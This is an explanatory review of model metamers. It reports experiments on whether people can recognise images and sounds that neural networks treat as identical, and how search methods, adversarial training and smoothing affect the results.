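The 2023 study used more networks, more participants and a longer search. It also included networks trained in quite different ways, to find out whether the failure came from one particular kind of training. The main experiments on these questions were:

| Models | Participants | Late-stage metamers |
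|---|---|---|
| Five vision networks trained on ImageNet | 22 | Recognition near chance |
| Five vision networks trained on larger collections | 21 | Recognition near chance |
| Two speech networks | 20 | Recognition far below natural speech |
| Four vision networks trained without labels | 21 and 23, in two experiments | Recognition approaching chance |
| Two vision networks trained on restyled photographs | 21 | As hard to recognise as with standard training |
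| One classical model of vision | 20 | Unrecognisable |
| One classical model of hearing | 20 | Unrecognisable |

The first five vision networks were AlexNet, VGG-19, ResNet50, ResNet101 and CORnet-S. Four of them ranked among the top 11 on Brain-Score at the time, so they were among the best available predictors of activity in the brain's visual areas. The other five became available later in the project and included two CLIP models, a large vision transformer and two networks trained on very large collections of web images. If the first group had failed only because they were trained on too few images, the second group should have done better.

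The experimenters chose 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories such as bear, bottle, clock and truck. In each trial, the participant saw a cross, then a photograph or metamer, then a patch of noise, each for 300 milliseconds, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Each of the 400 photographs appeared only once per participant, either in its natural form or as a metamer from one stage, so nobody could recognise a metamer by remembering the original.

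Participants did the experiment online, so some of them may not have been paying attention. Somebody who clicks at random gets one answer in 16 right, or 6.25 per cent, the same as somebody who looks carefully at unrecognisable pictures. To tell the two apart, the experimenters gave everyone a short trial run and mixed 16 very easy pictures into the main experiment, each identical to one of the icons. They excluded anyone who missed more than one. Across all 12 vision experiments, 270 of 417 people passed both checks. A pilot experiment had suggested that 18 participants would be enough to detect the smallest difference of interest with 95 per cent probability, so the experimenters aimed for 20 in each experiment.

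In an earlier laboratory version of the task, people identified 88.8 per cent of natural images correctly, and the online participants did at least as well. They also did well on metamers from the early stages, most of which closely resembled the original photographs. Their accuracy fell with each later stage, ending close to 6.25 per cent. The networks classified their own metamers as accurately as the natural photographs.

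This happened with all ten networks. For each one, Feather and colleagues found that people and the network differed significantly and that the gap changed significantly with the stage (P < 0.0001 for both). The effects were also very large. The difference between people and network accounted for 91 to 98 per cent of the combined variance from that difference and from chance variation between observers. Training on larger datasets did not change the overall pattern. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) generated metamers from several networks, including a vision transformer, and also found that late-layer metamers of single networks were unrecognisable.

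People can score low on metamers and still see something consistent in them. If everybody took the cat metamers for dogs, for example, accuracy on cats would be zero. To check for this, the experimenters pooled the answers of 104 participants to metamers from AlexNet and ResNet50. They recorded how often people chose each wrong category for each right one, and compared the pattern between random halves of the group. For metamers from late stages, the two halves agreed no more than they would by chance, which showed that people were guessing. In the McGovern Institute's *Study*, an account of the research for general readers, Feather described the metamers as lacking "interpretable features that a person could use to classify an object or word".

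The speech experiment followed the same plan. The two networks had different designs, but each began with a cochleagram, a picture of how much energy a sound has at each frequency over time, based on processing in the inner ear. Participants listened to two-second clips and typed the word they heard in the middle, choosing from 793 possible words. A random guess would be right about once in 800 trials, and eliminating some alternatives would help little. All participants had first passed a test to check that they were wearing headphones.

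In earlier laboratory tests, people had identified 86.3 per cent of the words in natural clips, and the online group was about as accurate. People's recognition dropped sharply for metamers made from the late stages of both networks, although the networks still assigned them the right words. These metamers sounded like noise to the experimenters.

### Networks trained without labels

All of the speech networks and most of the vision networks had learned from labelled examples. Children learn to recognise most things without thousands of labelled examples, so training on labels might explain why the networks differ from people. A network that only has to produce the right label can discard any information in a picture that it doesn't need for that.

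Feather and colleagues tested this idea with four self-supervised networks (SimCLR, MoCo_V2, BYOL and IPCL), which learn from images without category labels. Training involves making several altered versions of each image, for example by cropping it in different places, and adjusting the network to give them similar representations. Three of the four also learned to keep the representations of different images apart. The researchers compared each network with one of the same design trained with labels.

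Self-supervised networks gave similar results. Some had more recognisable metamers at intermediate stages, but recognition remained low and approached chance by the final stages. The mismatch can therefore arise without category labels.

These networks fail even though they are trained explicitly to ignore certain changes, such as a tighter crop, that people also ignore when they name an object. But training a network to ignore cropping doesn't prevent it from ignoring other things. The training would have to penalise every unwanted invariance, and teaching the network to tell ordinary photographs apart evidently leaves many unpenalised.

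### Texture is not the explanation either

People rely mainly on shape to recognise objects, whereas many image networks rely more on texture. Such a network may classify a cat with elephant skin as an elephant. This bias could explain the metamers if the networks kept the texture of the reference but lost the arrangement of its parts.

Researchers can reduce the bias by training on Stylized ImageNet, a version of the collection in which the photographs keep their shapes but have the textures of paintings. Texture then no longer helps identify the object, so the network has to use shape. Feather and colleagues generated metamers from a ResNet50 and an AlexNet trained this way and compared them with metamers from the standard versions.

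People found these metamers just as hard to recognise. Recognition declined with depth in much the same way for both kinds of training, with no significant difference between them (P = 0.979 for ResNet50 and 0.487 for AlexNet). This does not rule out a small benefit, but if texture bias were the main cause, removing much of it should have visibly improved recognition.

Models that predate deep learning have the same problem. HMAX, a much shallower model of vision, alternates steps of filtering and pooling that imitate cells in the visual cortex. By the last stage, people could not recognise its metamers. Spectemp, the classical model of hearing, measures how strongly a sound contains various patterns across time and frequency, then averages each measurement over the whole clip. People recognised speech well in metamers from the stages before the averaging, but not in those from the stage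 after it, because an average over two seconds does not preserve the order in which the sounds occurred.

### What a failed test proves

A network fails the test if people cannot recognise its metamers. According to Feather and colleagues, this rules the network out as a description of human perception. Their claim is that the representation at the failing stage does not contain enough information to produce people's answers, however the brain might process it afterwards.

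The brain may contain a model's representation even if people can't recognise the metamers made from it. Spectemp is the best example. There is considerable evidence that people use averages over time when they listen to sounds, even though metamers made from Spectemp's averages are unintelligible as speech. The brain may calculate such averages for one purpose and use more detailed information to recognise words. The experiment therefore rules out only the idea that the averages are enough for recognising speech. Similarly, the visual system could contain something like the late stages of a ResNet50 alongside representations that preserve more information.

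One might object that the metamers are too unnatural for a fair test, since the networks were not trained on static and people rarely have to name it. Feather and colleagues partly agree. Current networks have more parameters than the training data can determine, so training selects one of many functions that fit the data, and these functions would be expected to differ on strange inputs. They also cite several studies in which networks and people make similar judgements about natural or nearly natural stimuli.

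Still, the objection limits the conclusion but doesn't refute it. The test examines whether a network is a good account of how people respond to photographs, and a network can predict those responses well without being one. The searches also weren't designed to find strange inputs. In the 2019 study, Feather and colleagues contrast metamers with adversarial examples, which are designed to fool a particular network. A metamer only has to match the reference's activations, so the search could have produced a recognisable dog. They argue that this makes the failure more serious. Their argument is persuasive but incomplete, because every search started from noise, and that choice affects which of the many possible metamers the search finds.

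### What a pass does not prove

Passing the test means much less than failing it, because the input-copying network from the first section would pass perfectly without being able to recognise anything. The early stages of real networks come close to this. They discard so little that their metamers still look like the original photograph, which is the main reason people recognise them. A late stage could pass in a more interesting way, with metamers that look different from the original but still belong to its category. Recognition scores alone don't distinguish these two cases. Feather and colleagues suggest combining their test with the traditional one, in which people say whether two stimuli look the same.

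A pass is also weaker evidence than a failure. One unrecognisable metamer is enough to show that a network merges things that people keep apart, but recognisable metamers cannot show that it never does, because the equivalence class contains many inputs that the search did not find. Gradient descent also samples the class unevenly. It could find unrecognisable metamers more easily in one network than in another, which would distort a comparison of their scores. Feather and colleagues know of no reason to think that this happened, but could not fully exclude it.

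The 16-category task also overstates how well people recognize an image they can only partly make out. A participant who sees only a pair of wings has to choose between a bird and an airplane, and will be right about half the time. Feather and colleagues warn that people can score above chance even when the images are severely distorted. This matters for interpreting intermediate scores, such as those for networks with adversarial training, which a later section covers. For late-stage metamers from standard networks, participants scored close to chance even on this task.

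Passing the metamer test proves little, so the experimenters recommend using it alongside other tests. A candidate model of human vision must also recognise objects, make humanlike errors and predict brain activity, which the input-copying network could not do.

### Separating information instead of discarding it

None of these experiments explains why people and networks differ. Feather and colleagues suggest one possible reason, that human perception may not rely on invariant representations at all.

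Suppose a late stage of a hearing system contained two numbers, w for the word and t for the speaker. If a man and a woman say the same word, w is the same and t is different. A classifier that reads only w gives an answer that is invariant to the speaker. The representation itself is not invariant, because it still contains t, which other tasks can use. Researchers call such a representation "untangled" because each kind of information varies along its own direction. An invariant representation would contain only w.

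A metamer of the untangled stage must match the reference in both word and speaker. If the stage also encodes the voice's speed, pitch and location, the metamer must match those too. Each requirement excludes more of the sounds that would otherwise count as the same, so noise should be less likely to satisfy them all. A person with this kind of representation could recognise a word in any voice without treating any two voices as identical.

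Separation can only be part of the explanation. As the previous section showed, a stage with fewer numbers than the input must merge some inputs, however it arranges the information it keeps. Two networks could both separate words from speakers and still respond differently to static. The explanation also requires that a system keep enough information to exclude inputs that people would not recognise.

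Feather and colleagues suggest that training on several tasks might lead a network to separate information in this way. Their 2019 experiment tested the idea on a small scale with a network that learned both words and background sounds, but its deepest metamers were still unrecognisable. The self-supervised networks do not settle the question either. They learned without labels, but they were trained to give the same representation to different versions of an image, a kind of invariance that human perception may lack.

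Another suggestion is to use generative models. A standard classifier estimates how probable each category is, given the image, and can ignore anything that doesn't help distinguish the categories. A generative model estimates how probable the image is, given a category or some other hidden cause. It has to account for the whole image, so it should assign a very low probability to a patch of static given the category "dog". There was some evidence from small tasks that adding a generative objective brings networks closer to people. But in 2023, Feather and colleagues knew of no way to build generative models that recognise objects or speech as well as people do, so they could not test this explanation in the same way.

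## How the search method changes the result

Gradient descent from white noise reaches only some of the inputs that a network treats as the same, and these are not a random selection. For example, in the three-input network from the earlier sections, the equivalence class of the reference, (3, 1, 2), is the line of inputs whose first two numbers add up to 4 and whose third is 2. If each number can range from 0 to 4, the line runs from (0, 4, 2) to (4, 0, 2). The search preserves the starting difference between the first two numbers, which is small in the kind of noise that Feather and colleagues used, so in 95 per cent of runs the first number ends between 1.93 and 2.07. That range covers less than 4 per cent of the line and does not include the reference.

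Other searches end at different points on the line. A search that penalises differences between neighbouring numbers ends at (2, 2, 2), and one that moves as far as it can from the reference ends at (0, 4, 2). If a person recognised (2, 2, 2) but not (0, 4, 2), the network would pass the test that used the first search and fail the test that used the second.

### Three versions of the same search

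Researchers had reached conflicting conclusions about the late stages of image networks. Some found that the matching images were unrecognisable, while others published matching images that clearly resembled the originals. Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, trace the conflict to the quantity that each search minimises, which has the general form

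‖g(x) − g(x_t)‖ / ‖g(x_t)‖ + λR(x).

Here g(x) is the representation of the image x, and x_t is the reference. The first term is the matching error from the previous section. The regulariser R scores the image itself, and λ sets the weight of that score.

Nanda and colleagues compared three choices of R. Setting R to zero gives the search that Feather and colleagues used. A "human-leaning" regulariser favours images with some property of photographs, such as smoothness. For their main results, Nanda and colleagues did this by requiring the match to survive small rotations and changes of scale and colour, because this produced the best-looking images. An adversarial regulariser favours images that look different from the reference. It sets R to minus the LPIPS distance, so the total falls as the image moves away from the reference. LPIPS measures perceptual distance by comparing two images'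 activations in the early layers of a network tuned to human similarity judgements.

### What people and a stand-in for people reported

Paid online workers judged images that the search without a regulariser had matched to a reference at the penultimate layer. In the first task, they chose whether each image looked more like the reference or the noise from which the search had started. An image that still looks like noise scores close to 0 per cent, rather than the 50 per cent expected from guessing, because workers pick the noise. In the second task, they matched each image to one of three photographs, where guessing gives 33 per cent. Each survey had 100 images and was completed by three workers.

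| ImageNet network | Training | Two-choice task | Three-way matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Adversarial | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| ResNet50 | Standard | 5.3% | 38.4% |
| ResNet18 | Adversarial | 93.2% | 96.0% |
| ResNet18 | Standard | 0.0% | 33.3% |
| VGG16 | Adversarial | 95.5% | 91.8% |
| VGG16 | Standard | 0.0% | 34.0% |

When the three photographs were deliberately similar, matching accuracy for the adversarially trained ResNet50 fell only to 97.1 per cent. Among adversarially trained networks for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, scores in the two-choice task varied much more, from 38.8 per cent for VGG16 to 98.7 per cent for DenseNet121.

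The two-choice task is lenient. A score of 99.5 per cent means that workers found the results closer to the photograph than to static, so even a badly distorted picture could pass. Workers did not have to name an object, so the scores cannot be compared with the recognition rates in the previous section.

Surveys are expensive, so Nanda and colleagues used LPIPS instead of human judgments to compare the three regularisers. The next table gives the percentage of results that were closer, as measured by LPIPS, to the reference than to the starting noise.

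| Network and training | No regulariser | Human-leaning | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet ResNet50, adversarial | 51.0 | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet ResNet18, adversarial | 42.0 | 46.8 | 0.3 |
| ImageNet ResNet50, standard | 0.0 | 16.3 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 DenseNet121, adversarial | 82.8 | 86.3 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10 VGG16, adversarial | 0.3 | 41.4 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10 DenseNet121, standard | 0.0 | 26.6 | 0.0 |

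The human-leaning search raised the scores of most networks that had otherwise failed and narrowed the gap between good and bad ones. The adversarial search made every network look badly misaligned, including those that had done best in the surveys. Nanda and colleagues therefore recommend comparing networks using the search without a regulariser.

LPIPS is a rough substitute for human judges. It ranked the networks much as the workers did, but the adversarially trained ResNet50 scored about 54 per cent with LPIPS and 99.5 per cent with workers on the same task. The scores also depended heavily on which of four versions of LPIPS was used. When the search had no regulariser, the standard deviations were 35 percentage points or more for the two adversarially trained ImageNet networks in the table.

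The adversarial scores need extra caution because LPIPS was used both to guide the search and to score its results. LPIPS is itself a neural network, so a search could exploit its quirks to increase the measured distance without making the image look equally different to a person. The examples that Nanda and colleagues printed look nothing like their references, but no survey tested such images. This kind of search can also lower its total loss by accepting a slightly worse match in exchange for a larger distance, so the match needs a strict check.

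Nanda and colleagues found that changing the starting noise made little difference. When they repeated the adversarial search from much fainter noise, the ResNet50 score fell from 14.0 to 3.5 and the others stayed low. Feather and colleagues likewise found that different optimisation procedures changed how the metamers looked but left recognition poor. Starting from a photograph instead of noise makes a much larger difference. The ImageBind searches described earlier produced images that still looked like the photographs they started from.

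### Why natural-looking reconstructions misled

The human-leaning approach is older than the study of model metamers. In *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (2014), Mahendran and Vedaldi tried to reconstruct images from their representations by gradient descent. One of their regularisers was total variation, a penalty that adds up the differences in brightness between neighbouring pixels, each raised to a power β. With β = 1, a rise in brightness of 1 adds 1 to the penalty whether it happens in a single jump or in ten steps of 0.1. With β = 2, the jump still adds 1, but the ten steps together add only 0.1. They chose a β above 1 because lower values produced artefacts, and accepted some blurring as a result.

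The regulariser is there because networks trained to classify may discard much of an image's low-level detail. It puts some of that detail back by restricting the search to images that resemble photographs. This makes the pictures easier to look at, but a viewer cannot tell which details came from the representation and which from the regulariser.

A recognisable reconstruction, like any recognisable metamer, is weak evidence about the rest of its equivalence class, but it shows that the representation and the regulariser together contain enough information to restore the object. According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Mahendran and Vedaldi argued that sampling many reconstructions could reveal which images a representation treats as equivalent. A strong regulariser undermines this because it excludes most of those images in advance.

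Nanda and colleagues found that the human-leaning search could not reconstruct a reference image of random noise, because the regulariser removed the fine detail that makes up noise. Without a regulariser, workers matched 71 to 94 per cent of the results from the adversarially trained ResNet50 to the right noise image, depending on the type of noise.

A second way to invert a representation is to train another network to do it, which makes the prior implicit in that network. In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2015), Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a network to predict an image from its features. Once trained, it takes about 5 milliseconds per image. Training minimises the error in the image, not in the features, so the network learns to produce a weighted average of the natural images that could have given those features. This average may not belong to the equivalence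 class. For example, the absolute-value network from earlier gives 3 and −3 the same output, 3. If both inputs are equally common, their average is 0, for which the network outputs 0 instead of 3.

Feather and colleagues measured how much smoothness helps people recognise metamers. They made metamers from a standard AlexNet with and without two additions to the error, total variation and a penalty for pixel values outside the permitted range, and tried two step sizes. Twenty participants then named the images. The additions made the metamers significantly more recognisable, although the network and its equivalence classes had not changed. So the search accounts for part of a network's low score, but not all of it, because the smoothed metamers were still significantly less recognisable than unsmoothed ones from an adversarially trained AlexNet.

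### Searching as far away as possible

Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) reversed the usual aim in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*. Their method, Stretch-and-Squeeze, searches for the image that differs most from a reference image at one stage of the network while keeping a chosen unit's response at a later stage roughly constant. In most experiments, the unit was one of the network's outputs, such as the score for "cup".

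The search uses an evolutionary algorithm instead of gradients. The algorithm proposes 50 lists of 4,096 numbers at a time, and a separate network, trained on natural images, turns each list into a picture. The algorithm scores each picture on both goals, and ranks one above another if the first is at least as good on both and better on at least one. It then uses the best 30 per cent to choose the next 50 lists, for up to 500 rounds. Because the method needs only the responses, researchers could in principle use it on living brain cells, whose gradients nobody can calculate.

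The results depended on the stage at which the search stretched the image. In ResNet50, stretching the pixels mainly changed brightness and contrast, stretching a middle stage changed texture and colour, and stretching a late stage changed the viewpoint or added more objects.

These images are not model metamers in the sense used so far, because the search preserves one unit's response, and only loosely, instead of a whole representation. Many more images therefore qualify. In one experiment on an adversarially trained ResNet50, the reference was an image designed to excite the unit as much as possible. The unit's response to the new images was on average 34 per cent lower than its response to the reference. It was still usually within the top 0.1 per cent of responses to natural images, so the network still gave the category a very high score.

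Tausani and colleagues tested recognition using photographs from 12 categories as references. Twenty-five participants saw each image for 50 milliseconds, followed by noise, and then chose a category. For the standard ResNet50, they recognised images stretched at a late stage more often than those stretched at a middle stage or in the pixels. For the adversarially trained version, they recognised images less often when the stretching was done at deeper stages, although its images were easier to recognise overall.

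Tausani and colleagues also compared their images with metamers, using twelve other networks as the observers. For the late stage of the standard ResNet50, the results were:

| | Metamers | Stretch-and-Squeeze |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the reference at that stage | 357 | 858 |
| Recognised by standard networks | 31% | 78% |
| Recognised by adversarially trained networks | 12% | 64% |

The images further from the reference were therefore much easier to recognise. The picture-making network probably explains much of this. It was trained on natural images, and Tausani and colleagues suggest that it pulls the search strongly towards natural statistics. A search that keeps the "cup" score high while producing only fairly natural pictures is likely to produce a recognisable cup. Stretch-and-Squeeze pushes the image away from the reference, as the adversarial search does, but it also has a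 strong prior towards images that humans can recognise.

The standard network's metamers were poorly matched at the late stage. They were 357 from the images they were meant to match, almost as far as two natural photographs from the same category were from each other (385). For the adversarially trained network, these distances were 8 and 239. The standard network's metamers may therefore have failed Feather and colleagues' check against random pairs, and the comparison is weak evidence about what well-matched metamers of that network look like.

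### Matching several networks at once

If some of a network's invariances are peculiar to it, a search could filter them out by matching the reference image in several networks at once. An image that matches the reference in two networks can differ from it only in ways that both ignore. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* tested this with sets of three or four networks. The search improved the match in one network for ten steps, then in the next for ten, and cycled through the set thousands of times.

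The experimenters matched stages at 20, 50 and 80 per cent of each network's depth and had about 25 other networks classify the resulting metamers. At the 80 per cent stage, these networks gave the expected label to an average of 42 per cent of the metamers, compared with less than 20 per cent in most earlier experiments. Sets of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, produced recognisable metamers at this stage, but sets of standard vision transformers did not. Adversarially trained transformers produced images that looked natural but that other networks often misclassified.

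The experimenters did not test whether people could recognise the metamers, and the higher scores have two possible explanations. The networks may share the invariances that the task requires and differ in the rest, as the experimenters believe. But matching four networks also means matching far more activations, which would shrink the equivalence class even if no network had invariances of its own. Either way, a recognisable ensemble metamer does not count in favour of any one network in the set, since that network still treats its own unrecognisable metamers as the same as the reference.

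### Letting people steer the search

In all these methods, people see the images only after the search has finished. MAME, by Kamao and colleagues, instead uses people's answers during the search. It starts from a photograph and changes it until the viewer notices. The participant sees the original and the altered image, in either order, then sees one of them again and says which it was. After two correct answers in a row, the next change is smaller, and after any mistake it is larger. The size of the change therefore settles where the participant has an even chance of giving two correct answers in a row, which means 70.7 per cent of single answers are right.

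Kamao and colleagues took their directions of change from an early, a middle and a late layer of an adversarially trained ResNet50. They summarised each layer by how strongly its filters respond together, regardless of position, and found the three main ways each summary varies across 1,000 photographs. They tested eight participants on each of these, in both directions and at three distances from the point of gaze, which made 54 conditions with 25 trials each.

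People tolerated the largest changes along the directions from the early layer. The units differ between layers, so Kamao and colleagues also compared the images at the threshold using pixel contrast and three similarity measures. All four gave the same pattern. They conclude that the early layer agrees least with human vision.

This is compatible with the finding that early-stage metamers are easy to recognise, because the two experiments measure opposite mismatches. Every step in MAME changes the network's activations, so the altered image is no longer a metamer for the network. A high threshold means that the network separates images that people cannot tell apart. A network can do this and still have recognisable metamers, as the input-copying network does. The thresholds describe only a few directions, and people may be more or less sensitive along others.

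Raina and colleagues' scene metamers depend even more on people. Forty-five participants each viewed scenes from a set of 300, looking at between one and ten places in each scene. A generative model then generated a new scene from the details at those places and a blurred version of the whole. Participants judged 29.4 per cent of these new scenes to be the same as the original. When the model used randomly chosen places instead, 12 other participants judged 27.7 per cent to be the same, which was not a significant difference. Similarity in meaning predicted which scenes people judged to be the same, but similarity in pixels did not. All the measured features together explained only about 4 per cent of the variation in answers.

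In a follow-up with ten new participants and the same model, the acceptance rate rose to 54.5 per cent. Raina and colleagues attribute the rise to a new condition, in which the model received only the details and not the blurred scene. Pictures from that condition had an acceptance rate of only 8.4 per cent and probably made the others seem closer to the originals by comparison. The measured boundary of a human equivalence class therefore depends on the other conditions in the experiment.

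### Typical members, worst members and even sampling

The search from noise without a regulariser is the best of these methods for comparing how networks usually behave, because it adds the fewest biases. The adversarial search is better for finding out whether a network ever treats inputs that people distinguish as the same, but almost every network does, so it is of little use for ranking them. Stretch-and-Squeeze estimates the largest change that a unit tolerates, among the images its generator can produce. MAME and the scene metamers explore what people treat as the same, and reveal little about a network's own equivalence classes.

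Even without a regulariser, the results are typical only of the inputs that gradient descent reaches from noise. Nobody has a practical way to sample the equivalence class of a large network evenly. A random walk could stay within the class, but the class may consist of separate pieces, like 3 and −3 in the absolute-value network, and the walk could not move between them. Even in a connected class, there is no general way to check that a walk has run long enough to visit every part in the right proportion.

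Searches from different random starts find varied images, but they don't evenly sample all the images that produce the same response. ResNet50 takes 150,528 input numbers, so a small change in any of at least 150,527 independent directions leaves a single unit's response the same. The generator in Stretch-and-Squeeze limits the search to at most 4,096 dimensions. Tausani and colleagues collected 500 images for one unit at each of three stages, and by one estimate each set lay near a curved surface with only 10 to 30 dimensions. Some of the difference may be due to the small number of images, or to the search favoring the largest changes that keep the unit's response nearly the same.

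It is also unclear what "evenly" should mean, and what a typical member of a class looks like depends on how images are weighted. If every combination of pixel values counts equally, nearly all members of a large class will probably look like static, because nearly all possible images do. If images count in proportion to how often they occur in the world, nearly all members will look like photographs, and the network will seem to group images as people do.

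Recognition tests could support a much stronger conclusion if researchers fixed a weight for each member of the class and sampled members in proportion to those weights. If people then recognised all 400 members of such a sample, researchers could say with 95 per cent confidence that less than 0.75 per cent of the class, by weight, was unrecognisable. The present searches don't sample this way, so 400 successes in a row would put no limit on that share.

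## What makes metamers more recognisable

Training networks without labels, with more images, or with restyled photographs did not make late-stage metamers much easier to recognise. Adversarial training, which researchers developed to stop tiny changes to an image from changing a network's answer, did make them easier to recognise. So did reducing aliasing by smoothing activations before shrinking them.

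### How adversarial training works, and why it need not help

In ordinary training, the computer adjusts a network's weights to lower its error on each image. Adversarial training adds a step before this one. The computer first keeps the weights fixed and changes the image, within a set limit, to raise the error as much as it can. It then adjusts the weights to lower the error on the changed image, which keeps its original label. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, write the goal as

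min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L_θ(x + δ, y) ],

where x is an image, y its label, δ the change, ε the limit on its size, L_θ the error of a network with weights θ, and E the average over the training images.

The limit is meant to keep the change too small for people to notice. A common limit is a Euclidean length of 3 over the whole picture. Spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers of a typical input, a change of that size alters each number by about two steps on the usual 256-level brightness scale. Another option limits each number separately, to 4 or 8 steps.

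If the training succeeds, the network gives every image within ε of a photograph the same label as the photograph. This rules out some collisions. For example, an image within ε of a photograph of a dog cannot have the same late-stage representation as a photograph of a truck, because the network would then label it a truck.

But the guarantee covers only images within distance ε of a photograph. If a photograph and a patch of grey static differ by a quarter of the brightness range at a typical pixel value, the distance between them is about 97, more than thirty times the limit of 3. The training goal does not constrain images that far from any photograph, so a network could meet it perfectly and still give the static the same representation as the dog.

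### An early hint

Engstrom and colleagues compared ResNet-50 networks with standard and adversarial training. They changed one photograph until its penultimate-layer activations matched those of a second, target photograph. The result usually still looked like the starting photograph with the standard network, but it resembled the target with the adversarially trained one, even when they started from noise or the target showed something outside the training categories. They judged the results by eye and did not measure whether people could recognise them.

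They also limited how far the search could move from its starting image. In the standard network, a small move was enough to bring the image's representation close to the target's, but the adversarially trained network required a move much larger than the changes it had learned to withstand.

Adversarial training may make metamers more recognisable because it weakens the effect of small, noise-like changes to the image. In a standard network, these changes can move the representation a long way, so a search that starts from static can match a dog's activations while the picture still looks like static. After adversarial training, the search has to make larger changes, which in practice seem to add parts of a dog to the picture.

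On this account, the training may leave unrecognisable metamers in place and only make gradient descent less likely to find them. The adversarial search in the previous section, which looks for matches far from the reference, gives this reading some support because even in adversarially trained networks it found images that were very different from their references as measured by LPIPS.

### What people recognised

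Feather and colleagues tested five adversarially trained vision networks, three based on ResNet50 and two on AlexNet. The experiment on each design had twenty participants, who did the same 16-category task as before. Metamers from all five networks were significantly easier to recognise than those from the standard versions (P < 0.0001), and the effect was large.

Training control networks on random changes of the same size as the adversarial ones did not give the same benefit, so the improvement did not come simply from training on slightly altered pictures. Geometry probably explains much of the difference. In a space of 150,528 dimensions, a random change of length 3 is spread over so many directions that it moves an image only about 0.008 along any given one. Random changes therefore hardly ever move an image far in the few directions where the representation changes steeply, whereas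 an adversarial change can put its whole length into them.

The experimenters trained some hearing networks with changes to the sound wave and others with changes to the cochleagram, the output of the simulated ear. Training adjusts only the stages after the cochleagram.

Training with adversarial changes to the waveform made metamers easier to recognise in four of the five networks compared with standard versions. The exception was a version of CochResNet50, which showed no significant difference (P = 0.59). Adversarial changes to the cochleagram helped in every network tested, and helped more than changes to the waveform. Random changes again helped less than adversarial ones.

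Feather and colleagues conclude that training with changes at an intermediate stage may sometimes work better than training with changes to the input. One possible reason is that a small change to a sound wave can produce only certain patterns in the cochleagram. Training with changes to the wave would then not expose the learned stages to other patterns, which a metamer search could still use.

Late-stage metamers remained less recognisable than natural images and sounds in every network, even with the best training. In vision, the 16-category task makes this gap look smaller than it is, because people can guess the category from fragments.

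### More robustness does not mean better metamers

At first sight, networks that are more resistant to adversarial changes have more recognisable metamers, as we would expect if resistance itself caused the improvement. The next table compares several scores with how well people recognised the networks' metamers.

| Score | Networks | Rank correlation with recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness, vision networks with all kinds of training | 26 | 0.73 |
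| Robustness, hearing networks with all kinds of training | 17 | 0.63 |
| Robustness, adversarially trained vision networks only | 25 | 0.31 |
| Prediction of early visual areas V1 and V2 | 26 | 0.10 and 0.13 |
| Prediction of later visual areas V4 and IT | 26 | 0.40 and 0.45 |

The first two correlations came mostly from the gap between two groups. Adversarially trained networks were more robust and had more recognisable metamers than the rest, which is enough to produce a strong correlation even if robustness makes no difference within either group. Feather and colleagues therefore tested 25 adversarially trained networks from a public robustness benchmark. Robustness and metamer recognisability both varied widely among these networks, but the correlation between them, 0.31, was not significant (P = 0.099). With only 25 networks, the true value could plausibly lie between about −0.1 and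 0.6, so a moderate relationship remains possible.

Two variants of AlexNet provide a more direct comparison. Neither used adversarial training, and both were more robust than the standard AlexNet by about the same amount.

LowpassAlexNet smooths its activations wherever the standard version would only skip values. Suppose a row of activations alternates between 1 and 0, like fine white and black stripes. Keeping every second value gives 1, 1, 1, and so on, the same as solid white, so the network merges two patterns that people can easily tell apart. If it first averages neighbouring values, the stripes become 0.5 throughout and stay distinct from white. They now match a uniform grey, which is also how stripes look to people when they are too fine to see.

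VOneAlexNet instead begins with fixed filters modelled on the primary visual cortex, and adds random noise to their responses during training.

People recognised LowpassAlexNet's metamers far more often than VOneAlexNet's, but the two networks resisted ordinary adversarial examples equally well. Both also resisted fooling images (meaningless patterns that a network labels with confidence) and feature adversaries (covered in the next section) better than the standard network did. So two networks can be equally robust to adversarial examples and still differ greatly in how closely their invariances match those of humans.

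Smoothing helped mainly at the intermediate stages. LowpassAlexNet's final-stage metamers were little more recognisable than the standard network's, so aliasing only partly explains why metamers are hard to recognise.

### Unusual images and brain recordings

Models that were more accurate on unusual images, or better at predicting brain responses, did not reliably have more recognisable metamers either. For example, training on very large datasets generally improves accuracy on unusual images, but it did not make the final-stage metamers recognisable.

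For the brain comparisons, Feather and colleagues chose the stage of each network that best predicted activity in each visual area. They used metamers from that stage, so that both scores described the same representation. The correlations for V4 and IT, the inferior temporal cortex, look moderate. Without the correction for testing four areas, the IT result would have been significant, at about P = 0.02. The IT correlation was still well below 0.92, the highest value that the reliability of the two scores would allow.

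The brain data for hearing came from scans of eight people listening to 165 everyday sounds. In each region except the one that responds to speech, the correlation was slightly negative and not significant. A different method, which compares how similar the sounds are to one another in the network and in the brain, led to the same conclusion.

Some brain evidence favours adversarial training. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) cites recent work in which adversarially trained networks gave experimenters stronger control over neural responses than standard networks did. A network can give this control even if it corresponds only partly to the brain.

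### Which small changes matter to a network

Adversarial training also alters which small changes have the largest effect on a network's representation. Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions*, measured this with the Jacobian J, the table of rates introduced earlier. A network's sensitivity to a small change δ is ‖Jδ‖, the distance that the change moves the representation. For two changes δ₁ and δ₂, they calculate

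r = log( ‖Jδ₁‖ / ‖Jδ₂‖ ).

For the steps along (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) in the three-input network, r = log √2. Doubling all the weights would not change r, so r can be used to compare networks whose activations differ in scale.

The method searches for the pair of changes, called the principal distortions, that makes r vary most across a set of networks. Two images are enough to separate any number of networks, whereas comparing every pair of networks separately would need many more.

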